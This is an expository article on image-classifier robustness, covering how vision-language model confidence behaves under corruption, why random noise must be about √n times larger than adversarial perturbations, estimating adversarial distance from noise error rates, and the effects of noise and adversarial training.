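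The models were more likely to detect heavy blur and refuse to answer than to detect noise, which they sometimes misidentified as the dots of a pointillist painting. Borszukovszki and colleagues excluded refusals when calculating both accuracy and confidence, so a model that refuses the most damaged pictures can appear better calibrated. GPT-4V had the lowest calibration errors, but it also refused far more often than the other two models on the hard questions.

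In models with public weights, researchers can compare stated confidence with token probabilities on the same answers. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) did this with Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, which have about two billion parameters each. Each model identified the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options. It saw each photograph clean and with six kinds of damage, each at three severities, and the two models gave 3,800 answers in total. The paper measured internal confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

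Ferdous measured how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Qwen2-VL-2B | Accuracy | Separation by stated confidence | Separation by token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Motion blur, strongest | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
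| Low light with noise, middle | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Low light with noise, strongest | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Qwen's mean stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition, even when its accuracy was 22%. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did, except at the strongest low-light setting, where neither measure worked well. The result on clean images means little because it depends on a single wrong answer out of 100. The strongest motion blur provides better evidence, with seven wrong answers and a clear difference between the two measures.

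None of the conditions tested noise alone. The low-light pictures had Gaussian noise but were also much darker, and Ferdous did not separate the two effects. SmolVLM had less informative token probabilities than Qwen and rarely gave a percentage. The best of three ways of asking for one produced a usable number in only one of five attempts.

Calibration error would have hidden most of the difference between Qwen's two measures. A model that always states 90% and is right 99% of the time has an error of only 9 points, though its stated confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Ferdous also applied temperature scaling to one measure and obtained a T of 0.5 on clean pictures, which raises a confidence of 90% to nearly 99%. This reduced the calibration error on clean pictures from 9 points to 0.2 but increased it on the darkest pictures from 65 to 76. As with EVA, correcting underconfidence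 on clean pictures made overconfidence on damaged ones worse.

### Confident adversarial mistakes

Suppose a system sends a picture to a person whenever the classifier's confidence is below 80%. It will catch many noisy pictures, because random noise tends to shrink the correct class's lead, but it will miss any that the noise causes the classifier to mislabel with 80% confidence or more.

An adversarial perturbation can be much harder to catch because the attacker chooses how far past the decision boundary to push the picture. If the attack stops just past the boundary, the wrong class has a confidence of at most slightly over 50%, and the system would catch it. But the attacker can keep going until that confidence reaches, say, 99%. The system would then accept the wrong label, which would have a higher confidence than many correct ones.

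The researchers tested the density-based measure only against an attack that was not designed to raise confidence, which is an easier test than one that is. They attacked the whole ImageNet validation set, about 50,000 pictures, with a method that looks for a small change sufficient to alter the label. The density-based measure did better, with confidence rising above its clean value in 2,214 cases, compared with 5,795 for softmax.

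Rawat and colleagues found that their Bayesian networks were about as uncertain under attack as under Gaussian noise, and proposed using this uncertainty to detect attacks. Their closest comparison used an attack that changed each pixel value by 0.5 and noise with a σ of 0.5. Before clipping, the two changes have about the same Euclidean length, so the attack was as large as clearly visible noise. Uncertainty also rose under weaker attacks, but these were designed only to make the label wrong, not to keep uncertainty low.

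An attacker who knows how a system measures confidence can target that measure directly. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, found that small changes to a picture could raise a model's confidence in wrong answers and lower it in right ones without changing the answers.

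## Why random noise must be far larger than an adversarial perturbation: the square-root-of-dimension result

Random noise has to be larger than an adversarial perturbation by a factor that depends mainly on n, the number of pixel values. If the decision boundary near a picture is roughly flat, random noise typically has to be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation before it crosses the boundary. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, that is nearly 400 times.

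### The first comparison

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and compared them with random noise. Given a picture and a wrong label, the attack searched for the shortest change that would make the network give that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The search was approximate and balanced the length of the change against the network's loss for the wrong label.

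Most of their tests used MNIST digits, which are greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so n = 784. They measured each perturbation by its root mean square change per pixel, which is its Euclidean length divided by √n and is directly comparable with σ.

| Network | Average adversarial change per pixel (every label wrong) | Errors with Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | Errors with Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
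| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Classifier on top of an autoencoder | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Random noise about five times as strong as the adversarial change made the first two networks mislabel only about one digit in 20. Szegedy and colleagues show digits with added noise whose σ is 1, as large as the whole pixel range. People can hardly read them, but the classifier still labelled 51% correctly. A linear classifier was about as vulnerable to attack as the networks, with an average adversarial change of 0.062.

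Perturbations made for one network often caused errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues enlarged these perturbations for one network to 0.1 per pixel and added them to test digits. A network of a different size, trained on the same 30,000 digits, mislabelled 98% of the altered test digits, and one trained on 30,000 other digits mislabelled 43%. With Gaussian noise of the same strength, both networks mislabelled fewer than 3%. The direction of a change therefore mattered far more than its length.

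Changing ImageNet photographs by an average of only 0.0065 per pixel made AlexNet classify them as "ostrich". For a 224 by 224 colour picture, this change has a Euclidean length of about 2.5.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits, but that are scattered so densely that almost every picture has one nearby. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which are found between any two real numbers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear functions. If so, the errors need not be rare, and random noise would miss them only because it hardly moves the picture towards a nearly flat boundary.

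### The calculation for a flat boundary

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much longer random noise has to be. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance D from the picture, so that D is the adversarial distance. The shortest route to the boundary is perpendicular to it. A step of length L in any other direction brings the picture closer by only L × u, where u is the share of the step that points along the perpendicular. To reach the boundary, the step needs a length of:

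L = D ÷ u

A direction in n dimensions is a unit vector with n components, whose squares add up to 1. In a random direction no component is favored, so each square averages 1/n, and u, the component pointing straight toward the decision boundary, typically has a size of about 1/√n. Random noise must therefore have a length of about D × √n to reach the boundary, where D is the shortest distance to it.

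In three dimensions the effect is small, because a random unit vector's typical component along any fixed direction is 1/√3, or 0.58. In a 224 by 224 colour picture, it is 1/388, or 0.0026. Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√n, so it moves the picture only about σ towards the boundary or away from it. The rest of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and doesn't change the picture's distance from it.

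The factor √n is only typical, since some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary. If the picture can move either way along a random line, half of all lines reach a flat boundary within about 1.5√n × D. For the middle 90% of lines, the distance is between 0.5√n × D and 16√n × D.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a cauliflower, which they altered with random noise and, separately, with an adversarial perturbation until the network VGG-F labelled it "artichoke". The random noise is plainly visible, but the adversarial perturbation is not.

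### A classifier that adds up brightness

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) had already proved the result for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are exactly flat. Their example uses pictures of a single vertical or horizontal line. Pictures with a vertical line are also very slightly brighter all over, and those with a horizontal line very slightly darker. A linear classifier can label them all correctly by adding up the pixel values, without detecting the line's direction.

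A picture of 50 by 50 pixels has n = 2,500. If the shift in brightness is 0.002 per pixel, the sum for a vertical picture is 2,500 × 0.002 = 5 above the classifier's threshold. An attacker can remove this margin by darkening every pixel by 0.002, a change with a Euclidean length of 0.1. With random noise, most of the increases and decreases cancel out in the sum. If the noise in each pixel is independent and has standard deviation σ, the change in the sum has standard deviation 50σ, so σ has to reach 0.1 before a typical change is as large as 5. This is √2,500 = 50 times the attacker's change of 0.002 per pixel.

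The square root of the dimension gives only the ratio between the sizes of the random noise and the adversarial perturbation. The adversarial distance itself depends on what the classifier has learned. In a version with 2 by 2 pictures, it was 0.1 for the brightness classifier and 0.71 for one that responded to the direction of the line.

The 2015 study also tested support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on distinguishing handwritten fours from fives, with every image scaled to a Euclidean length of 1. For a linear machine, the average adversarial distance was 0.08, while random noise needed a length of 0.97 before 1% of noisy copies changed label. The ratio is about 12, smaller than the square root of the 784 pixels, which is 28, because 1% of copies cross the boundary well before typical noise reaches it. For a flat boundary, the exact factor at 1% is 0.43√n, which is also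 about 12.

Noise with a length of 0.97 is almost as long as the digit and longer than the average distance from a digit to the nearest training example of the other class, which was 0.72. Two classifiers with curved boundaries had ratios of about 11 and 10, so a modest amount of curvature made little difference.

The calculation fits the 2013 results less well. Noise with a σ of 1 was only about 16 times as strong as the adversarial changes, well short of 28, but it made the classifier mislabel half the digits. Each digit has nine rival classes, so noise can push it across any of several boundaries. The strength of the adversarial changes is also an average, and digits closer to a boundary are mislabeled with less noise. The early attack may also have missed smaller perturbations, which would make the true ratio larger than 16.

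### A little freedom for the attacker

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard also studied semi-random noise, a case between random noise and a full attack. The attacker can combine m randomly chosen directions in any way but can't use any others. The attacker can only move along a single random line when m = 1, while every perturbation is available when m equals the input dimension n.

The m directions together contain more of the perpendicular than any one of them does. On average, the squared share is m/n instead of 1/n, so the shortest perturbation that the attacker can build has a length of about:

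D × √(n ÷ m)

If m is 1% of n, or 1,505 random directions out of 150,528 in a 224 by 224 colour picture, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the best one, which may still be too faint to see. Using ten random directions instead of one reduces this factor from 388 to about 123. With m = 10, the perturbation that turned the cauliflower into an artichoke was much less visible than the random noise.

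The estimate also becomes more precise as m grows. If the boundary between two classes is flat and m is at least 250, the required length has at least a 70% probability of being between 0.89 and 1.14 times the estimate, a narrower range than is possible for a single random direction.

In another demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues built the perturbation only from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed in the picture at random positions and sizes. This gave about one direction for every 228 dimensions, so the formula predicts that the perturbation must be 15 times larger than the smallest adversarial one. The resulting pattern of faint words made the network classify the picture as "pineapple", although it looked the same as the original. The words are not truly random directions, so the formula applies only loosely.

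An attacker who can choose the directions may do better than the formula predicts. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) measures how often attacks succeed in random subspaces of different sizes, and notes that some specific subspaces probably allow a higher success rate.

### Curved boundaries

A neural network's boundary is not exactly flat, and its curvature matters more for random noise than for an attack because random noise moves the image much further. Suppose the boundary is part of a large sphere with radius R. Over a sideways distance L, it bends away from its flat approximation by about L²/(2R). A random perturbation is about D√n long and almost entirely sideways, so the bend is about nD²/(2R). The flat calculation works only if this bend is small compared with D, which requires R to be much larger than nD/2. For a 224 by 224 colour picture,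 nD/2 is about 75,000 times the adversarial distance D.

Fawzi and colleagues define curvature by fitting balls against the boundary. At each point, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and keep the smaller of the two. The curvature of the whole boundary is 1 divided by the smallest radius among the balls kept. It is zero for a flat boundary and 1/R for a sphere of radius R.

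Their theorem then requires:

curvature × distance to the boundary ≤ (0.2 ÷ ζ) × (m ÷ n)

The number ζ depends on m and on how certain the result should be. It is close to 1 when m is large, but enormous for a single random direction. For example, suppose there are two classes, the input is a 224 by 224 colour picture, and the guarantee must hold with a probability of at least 80%. Every ball must then have a radius of at least about 550 times the distance to the boundary for a search in 1% of the dimensions, and at least about 800 million times that distance for fully random noise.

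A boundary that doesn't meet this condition may still follow the square-root rule. The condition is needed only for the proof to cover every smooth boundary, and Fawzi and colleagues note that weaker conditions are enough when the boundary's general shape is known. With many classes, the condition applies separately to the boundary between the picture's own class and each nearby class, so sharp corners where several regions meet are allowed.

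The curvature of a real network's boundary is hard to measure in thousands of dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues plotted flat slices through the boundary, each containing the adversarial direction and one random direction. The boundaries looked almost straight except at the corners. In one plot, the curvature was low enough to meet the condition when m is about a thousandth of n. This is encouraging, but a boundary could still bend sharply in directions outside the slices.

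### Tests on trained networks

The main experiment compared the measured length of semi-random perturbations with the prediction D√(n/m). Fawzi and colleagues tested LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. They averaged over 1,000 pictures for each network and drew new random directions for every picture. A ratio of 1.00 means the measured length matched the prediction.

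| Share of dimensions searched (m/n) | Predicted factor | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 1/36 | 6 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 1/64 | 8 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The prediction was within 10% in every case, even though the adversarial distance is the only property of the network in the formula. Individual pictures varied more, especially at low m. For MNIST at 1/100, the standard deviation was 0.34.

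The experiment stops at a predicted factor of 10 and does not test fully random noise. For the ImageNet networks, a single random direction is 1/150,528 of the dimensions, and the predicted factor is 388. The small rise in the ratios towards the bottom of the table could continue or level off. A test of single random directions would need to use the median required length instead of the average. For a perfectly flat boundary the average is infinite, because a few directions run almost parallel to it.

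The search that produced both lengths in each ratio can also miss the shortest perturbation. If it overestimates both lengths by the same proportion, in the full space and in the random subspace, the ratio is unaffected. The table is therefore better evidence for the square-root rule than for the adversarial distances.

### Fully random noise and other kinds of noise

Two years later, Franceschi and colleagues tested fully random noise and extended the theory to noise that is stronger in some pixels than in others. They replaced the curvature condition with a more local one. Near its closest point to the picture, the boundary must lie between two parallel planes, over a region at least as wide as the noise is long. If each plane's distance from that point is 10% of the adversarial distance, the limits on the predicted noise length widen by 10%. This condition allows sharp folds in the boundary,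 which ReLU networks often produce.

For ordinary Gaussian noise, the factor is again about √n. When the noise varies in strength between pixels or is correlated between neighbouring pixels, the factor depends on how much of the noise is perpendicular to the decision boundary. If all of it is, the random noise needs to be only about as large as the adversarial perturbation.

If the size of a change is measured by the largest change to any pixel, the factor also depends on the classifier. For uniform noise and a typical boundary, the factor still grows in proportion to √n. But if a classifier's output depended on only one pixel, random noise would need to be only about as large as the adversarial change, however many pixels the picture had.

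Franceschi and colleagues tested VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet photographs. They added several kinds of uniformly distributed noise, increasing the strength of each until 1.5% of the noisy copies changed label. Their formula predicted VGG-19's tolerance accurately, even though they had set its one constant using a linear classifier of handwritten digits. For noise measured by Euclidean length, the formula implies that the noise must be about 0.51√n times as large as the adversarial perturbation, or roughly 200 times for pictures of this size. This factor is below √n, which is 388 here, because it refers to the strength at which the first 1.5% of copies fail.

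Franceschi and colleagues then added Gaussian noise of the same typical length to only the nearly white pixels of 30,000 photographs. The theory predicts that 15% of the noisy copies will change label when the noise is between 0.5√n and 2√n times the adversarial distance. Most of the results fell roughly in this range, but photographs with many white pixels sometimes tolerated more noise. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the network's label depends on them less than the theory assumes.

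The same reasoning explains why coarse rounding of pixel values does little harm. Rounding changes each value by a small, nearly random amount, and the effects of these changes on the label mostly cancel out. VGG-19 gave most of 8,000 test photographs the same label even when each value was rounded to one of only eight levels (3 bits).

These experiments are good evidence for the rule in the networks they used, but none of those networks is newer than 2014. Training with noise or adversarial examples could change the shape of the boundary, and neither study tested networks trained that way.

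### Networks with random weights

The square-root rule does not explain why the adversarial distance is so small in the first place. Mathematicians have approached this by studying networks before training, when their weights are still random. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes and n weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its output for a picture is typically about as large as the picture's own Euclidean length. Moving the picture directly towards the boundary changes the output by about √n per unit of distance. The adversarial distance is therefore about:

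length of the picture ÷ √n

Random noise would have to be about √n times longer than this, or roughly as long as the picture itself.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that random convolutional networks also have adversarial perturbations of about this size. A single step in the direction that changes the output fastest finds one with a probability of at least 95%.

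The proof rests on three properties that hold with high probability. First, the network's output for the picture is within a constant a of zero, the value at which the label changes. Second, the slope of the output at the picture is at least a constant C. Third, the slope changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C, so it stays at or above 2C/3. Moving steadily downhill for that distance lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the label changes. Neither a nor C grows with n, the number of values in the picture, while the picture's length grows in proportion to √n as long as most of its values are not close to zero.

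The theorem applies to networks with two classes, a fixed number of layers and normally distributed weights. It excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of ReLU. The number of channels, which are the values the network holds for each position in the picture, must not grow much from one layer to the next, and even the input needs more channels as the picture gets larger. AlexNet's first layer goes from three colour channels to 96, so ordinary image networks probably don't meet these conditions even before training.

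*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves an earlier theorem that does cover ReLU, again for a fixed number of layers. For activation functions that are symmetric about zero, the theorem requires only that the first layer be convolutional and random, and it allows any depth. It shows that a nearby adversarial example exists but gives no method for finding it. Its general guarantee also shrinks with the square root of the number of input channels, not the number of pixel values, so it gives no useful distance for colour pictures, which have only three channels.

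Neither theorem covers trained networks. Training adjusts the weights to separate the classes, which could move the boundary further from the pictures or closer to them. Daniely cites separate proofs that trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples. For deeper trained networks, the evidence that the adversarial distance is small comes from attacks that find such examples.

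## Predicting the nearest adversarial example from errors in noise

The square-root rule uses the distance to an adversarial example to calculate how much random noise would cause the same error. Ford and colleagues use the same geometry in reverse, calculating the distance to a classifier's nearest error from its error rate in noise. They conclude that a classifier that mislabels even 1% of noisy copies should have errors at about the distances where attacks find them, so the closeness of adversarial examples is not surprising.

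### The formula for a flat boundary

Suppose a classifier labels a picture correctly, its decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance D, and everything beyond the boundary is an error. Noise then changes the label only if it carries the picture more than D in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The part of Gaussian noise that points in any one direction is a normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, however many pixel values the picture has. The noise error rate is the probability that this number is larger than D:

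noise error rate = 1 − Φ(D ÷ σ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is below t. Solving for D gives the formula:

adversarial distance = σ × z(1 − noise error rate)

The function z is the normal quantile function, the inverse of Φ. For example, z(0.99) is 2.33 because a standard normal variable is below 2.33 in 99% of draws.

If a classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies at a σ of 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away (2.33 × 0.1). This calculation does not use the input dimension n, but noisy copies are typically farther from the clean picture when n is larger. With three pixel values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, it is 5.54 away, 24 times as far as the nearest error.

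| Noise error rate | Distance to the boundary, in multiples of σ | Distance at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.37 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 0.48 |

Cutting a classifier's error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance to its nearest error. In *The Robustness Problem*, Gilmer gives an example with larger noise. If a classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies at a distance of 79 from the original image, it should have an error at a distance of about 0.5.

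A classifier would need almost perfect accuracy in noise for its nearest adversarial example to be far away. Ford and colleagues calculate that a classifier with a flat boundary would have to mislabel fewer than one noisy copy in 10¹⁵ to have no errors within a distance of 5, even when the noise has a σ of 0.6, which is more than half the pixel range. Changes smaller than 5 are almost invisible on ImageNet pictures, even when a program chooses them to minimize a standard measure of similarity to the original.

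### Measured distances against the line

To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found, for each test picture, the σ at which a network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies. They then used projected gradient descent to search for the error nearest the clean picture. If the boundary is flat, the distance to that error should be 2.33 times σ, so a plot of distance against σ should follow a straight line.

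On CIFAR-10, they tested an ordinarily trained network, one trained on noisy images with σ up to 0.4, and one trained adversarially. On ImageNet, they tested an ordinary Inception v3 and one trained on noisy images, but found no publicly available adversarially trained network that withstood strong attacks. Each point in their plot shows the median σ and the median distance for 50 images.

Most points were close to the line. The adversarially trained network was the farthest from it, and its nearest errors were farther from the pictures than the formula predicted. Each point is a median for a group of pictures, so individual pictures can be much farther from the line.

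The attack searched only up to a distance of 1, so the plot shows any larger distance as 1. The line reaches 1 at a σ of 0.43. For pictures that tolerate more noise than that, the plot can't confirm the formula, and it may understate how far the adversarially trained network's distances are above the line.

A more serious problem is that attacks give only upper bounds on the adversarial distance. If an attack finds an error at the distance the formula predicts, the nearest error could still be much closer. The test is therefore good evidence that noise errors come with nearby adversarial examples, but weaker evidence that these examples are no closer than a flat boundary would put them. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026), which uses attacks in the same way, notes a trade-off between how well an attack finds errors and how long it takes to run.

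### Three predictions for two datasets

Ford and colleagues also give figures for single pictures, which make it possible to check the formula directly.

| Picture and rival class | σ | Noise error rate | Predicted distance | Distance found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% as printed | 0.081 as printed | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10, picture used for further plots | 0.05 | about 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |
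| ImageNet panda, "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.246 | 0.189 |

The printed error rate and predicted distance for "frog" do not agree. At a σ of 0.04, the printed error rate of 0.21% gives a distance of 0.115, while the printed distance of 0.081 corresponds to an error rate of about 2.1%. A misplaced decimal point in the error rate would explain the difference. The attack found an error at about twice the predicted distance if the true rate was 2.1%, and at 1.4 times if it was 0.21%.

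The second prediction, based on the paper's error rate for that picture, is only slightly below the distance the attack found. For the panda, the attack found an error, "miniature poodle", closer than predicted. If the boundary were flat and at a distance of 0.189, about 0.9% of the noisy copies would cross it, nine times the 0.1% printed in the paper. Unless the printed rate is far too low, the boundary probably bulges towards the picture near that error.

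A further attack on the panda, which could aim for any wrong class, found an error at a distance of 0.024, where the network labelled the picture "indri", a kind of lemur. That is a tenth of the distance predicted for "miniature poodle". The prediction applies only to that class, because it is based on the share of noisy copies labelled "miniature poodle". If the boundary with "indri" were also flat, noise with a σ of 0.08 would push 38% of the noisy copies across it. So either the network mislabelled far more noisy copies than the 0.1% it labelled "miniature poodle", or the boundary with "indri" was far from flat. The paper gives no error rate for "indri" that would show which.

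Using the total error rate for all rivals causes a different problem. When there are several rivals, the formula can place the nearest error too close, even if every boundary is perfectly flat. Suppose nine rivals each account for a ninth of a 1% error rate, and no noisy copy crosses two boundaries. Each rival then has an error rate of 0.11%, which puts its boundary at 3.06σ, but using the total of 1% would put the nearest boundary at 2.33σ.

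### Slices through the boundary

For two of these pictures, Ford and colleagues plotted a flat slice of image space through the clean picture, an error found with random noise and an error found by an attack. In both slices the boundary looked nearly straight, and the two errors lay in the same connected region. The attack's error differed from the others in the region only in being closer to the clean picture.

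Other slices were less tidy. In one, the classifier gave the attack's error and the noise error different labels. In another, which passed through the clean picture and two noise errors, the boundary did not come near the clean picture. A flat boundary would also look this way in a slice almost parallel to it, so this is not evidence that the boundary is curved.

Averaging many noise errors offers another check, because the parts of the noise parallel to the boundary should cancel, leaving mostly the part that pushed the images across it. Ford and colleagues averaged a large number of errors for the picture with an error rate of 1.7%. The average was 0.33 from the clean picture, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy. With a flat boundary and an unlimited number of errors, it would be about 0.12 away. The extra distance could come from noise that had not fully cancelled or from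 a boundary that is not flat.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that the distance to the boundary increased smoothly from one axis of a subspace to the next. If the first axis is the shortest route and the others are at right angles to it, a single flat boundary would not give this result, because moving along the other axes would never reach the boundary. Trained networks seem to have nearby errors in many directions, though each group of errors could still have a nearly flat boundary of its own.

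### Confidence and steepness

It would be convenient to replace the error rate in the formula with the probability a classifier gives the correct class, which takes one prediction instead of thousands. This doesn't work because the adversarial distance depends on how steeply the correct class's logit lead changes as the picture changes, as well as on the size of the lead. Near the picture, for one rival class:

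adversarial distance ≈ logit lead ÷ steepness

Steepness here is how many logits the lead falls per unit of distance in the direction where it falls fastest. Two classifiers with two classes each can both have a lead of 5, and therefore a confidence of 99.3%, but differ in steepness. With a steepness of 50, the boundary is 0.1 away, and noise with a σ of 0.1 makes the classifier wrong 16% of the time. With a steepness of 5, the boundary is 1 away, and the same noise almost never changes the label.

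Temperature scaling divides the lead and the steepness by the same number, so it changes confidence without changing the noise error rate or the adversarial distance.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, give the corresponding formula for noise. With two classes and a linear classifier:

share of noisy copies that keep their label = Φ(lead ÷ (σ × steepness))

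The lead divided by the steepness is the adversarial distance, so this is the flat-boundary formula again. The noise error rate depends on this ratio, which can't be determined from confidence alone. With more than two classes, a noisy copy can be past two boundaries at once, so adding up the rates for each rival would count some errors twice. Han and colleagues avoided this by including the angles between the boundaries in their calculation, and found that the boundaries in real networks were not at right angles.

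Their method takes much less computation than counting errors, which needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each picture for a stable result with networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But it relies on the steepness at the clean picture, so it becomes less accurate as σ increases or the boundary curves more. *Neural Expansion* (2026) gives an exact version of the distance formula along any one direction, with a remainder that accounts for the lead not falling in a straight line.

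The remainder can be large. In the CIFAR-10 example with a clean confidence of 99.9995%, the nearest error that Ford and colleagues found was only 0.12 away, so high confidence on a clean image does not guarantee that the boundary is far away. The network gave the wrong class a probability of 61.4% at that error and 99% at a point 0.07 further in the same direction. If only two classes matter, the correct class's lead fell by 12.7 logits over the first 0.12, or about 106 per unit of distance, but by only about 59 per unit over the next 0.07.

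Logits from repeated noisy copies would be more useful than a single confidence. For a linear classifier, the standard deviation of the lead under noise is σ times the steepness, so:

adversarial distance = σ × mean lead ÷ standard deviation of the lead

If noise with a σ of 0.25 gives a mean lead of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, the estimated distance to the boundary is 1. This estimate works even when the noise causes no errors, but it assumes that the lead keeps falling at the same rate all the way to the boundary.

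### A theorem about noisy pictures

The formula for clean pictures depends on the boundary being flat. Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for errors of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Suppose a classifier mislabels a certain share of noisy copies, and that share is below one half. The inequality guarantees that at least half of all the noisy copies are within a certain distance of an error:

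median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ σ × z(1 − noise error rate)

The right-hand side is the same as in the flat-boundary formula. If 1% of noisy copies at a σ of 0.1 are errors, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error. A more general form covers any distance r:

share of noisy copies within r of an error ≥ Φ(z(noise error rate) + r ÷ σ)

With the same 1% error rate and σ, at least 95% of the noisy copies are within 0.40 of an error. Replacing 95% with 50% gives the bound on the median distance.

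The theorem is related to the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape with a given area. If a set of errors expands by a small distance in every direction, it takes in more of the noisy copies. Among all sets that contain 1% of the copies, a set that fills one side of a flat boundary takes in the fewest new ones. A flat boundary therefore keeps a typical noisy copy as far from the nearest error as possible at that error rate.

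The inequality does not apply to the clean picture. A classifier could be right about every picture within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 picture and wrong about everything farther away. At a σ of 0.1, it would misclassify about 1% of the noisy copies. The clean picture would be 5.71 from the nearest error, almost 25 times as far as the flat-boundary formula predicts, but a typical noisy copy would be only about 0.16 from one. Errors in a thin sliver could also lie far closer to the clean picture than the formula predicts. The noise error rate can be used to estimate the clean picture's adversarial distance only because there is evidence that real boundaries are roughly flat.

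Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the theorem's limit. For each test picture, they made 1,000 noisy copies, ran a 200-step attack on each copy and took the median distance to an error. All five networks were close to the limit, which suggests that their nearest errors could not be much farther from noisy pictures unless the networks made fewer errors in noise. But the attack again gives upper estimates, so the true distances could be further below the limit than the measured ones.

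For about 40% of the test pictures, a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested on noise with a σ of 0.1 still mislabelled at least one in 1,000 noisy copies. The theorem implies that at least half of the noisy copies of each of these pictures are within 0.31 of an error.

### Noise training and adversarial training

If the nearest error and the errors in noise belong to the same region, moving that region's boundary farther from the image should reduce both problems. In the tests by Ford and colleagues, noise training and adversarial training each increased both the σ that caused a 1% error rate and the distance to the nearest error found. Noise training had more effect on σ, and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

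Adversarial training also improved accuracy on some non-adversarial corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised accuracy from 59.3% to 82.8% on shot noise and from 51.1% to 80.2% on glass blur. Like noise training, it lowered accuracy on images with fog or low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.

A much larger comparison found the same imbalance in a starker form. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained 229 networks on seven datasets with 13 training methods. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

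| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Labels kept, Gaussian noise at 0.08 | Labels kept, Gaussian noise at 0.12 | Accuracy under strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 61.9% | 30.6% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 92.2% | 70.5% | near 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 96.7% | 91.5% | 46.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes classifiers resistant to noise "for free", but that training on noise does not make them resistant to attacks. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes earlier work on random perturbations in the same way.

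The comparison favours adversarial training too much, because the noise columns include only pictures that the network labelled correctly when clean. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives a rough figure for all pictures. The noise-trained network then gets about 86% right at a noise strength of 0.08, compared with 81% for the adversarially trained network, but only 66% at 0.12, compared with 77%.

The near-zero accuracy under attack could be consistent with the finding by Ford and colleagues that noise training moderately improves adversarial robustness. Ford and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest error, while Zhang and colleagues counted how many pictures were still classified correctly after an attack of fixed size. That size was presumably about 0.03 per pixel value, the strength Zhang and colleagues emphasise in their noise tests. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.03 moves a picture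 by a distance of 1.7. If noise training tripled the distance to the nearest error from 0.2 to 0.6, an attack of that size could still succeed on every picture.

MNIST is an exception to the link between robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small perturbations did worse than an ordinary network in most kinds of noise.

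| Pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
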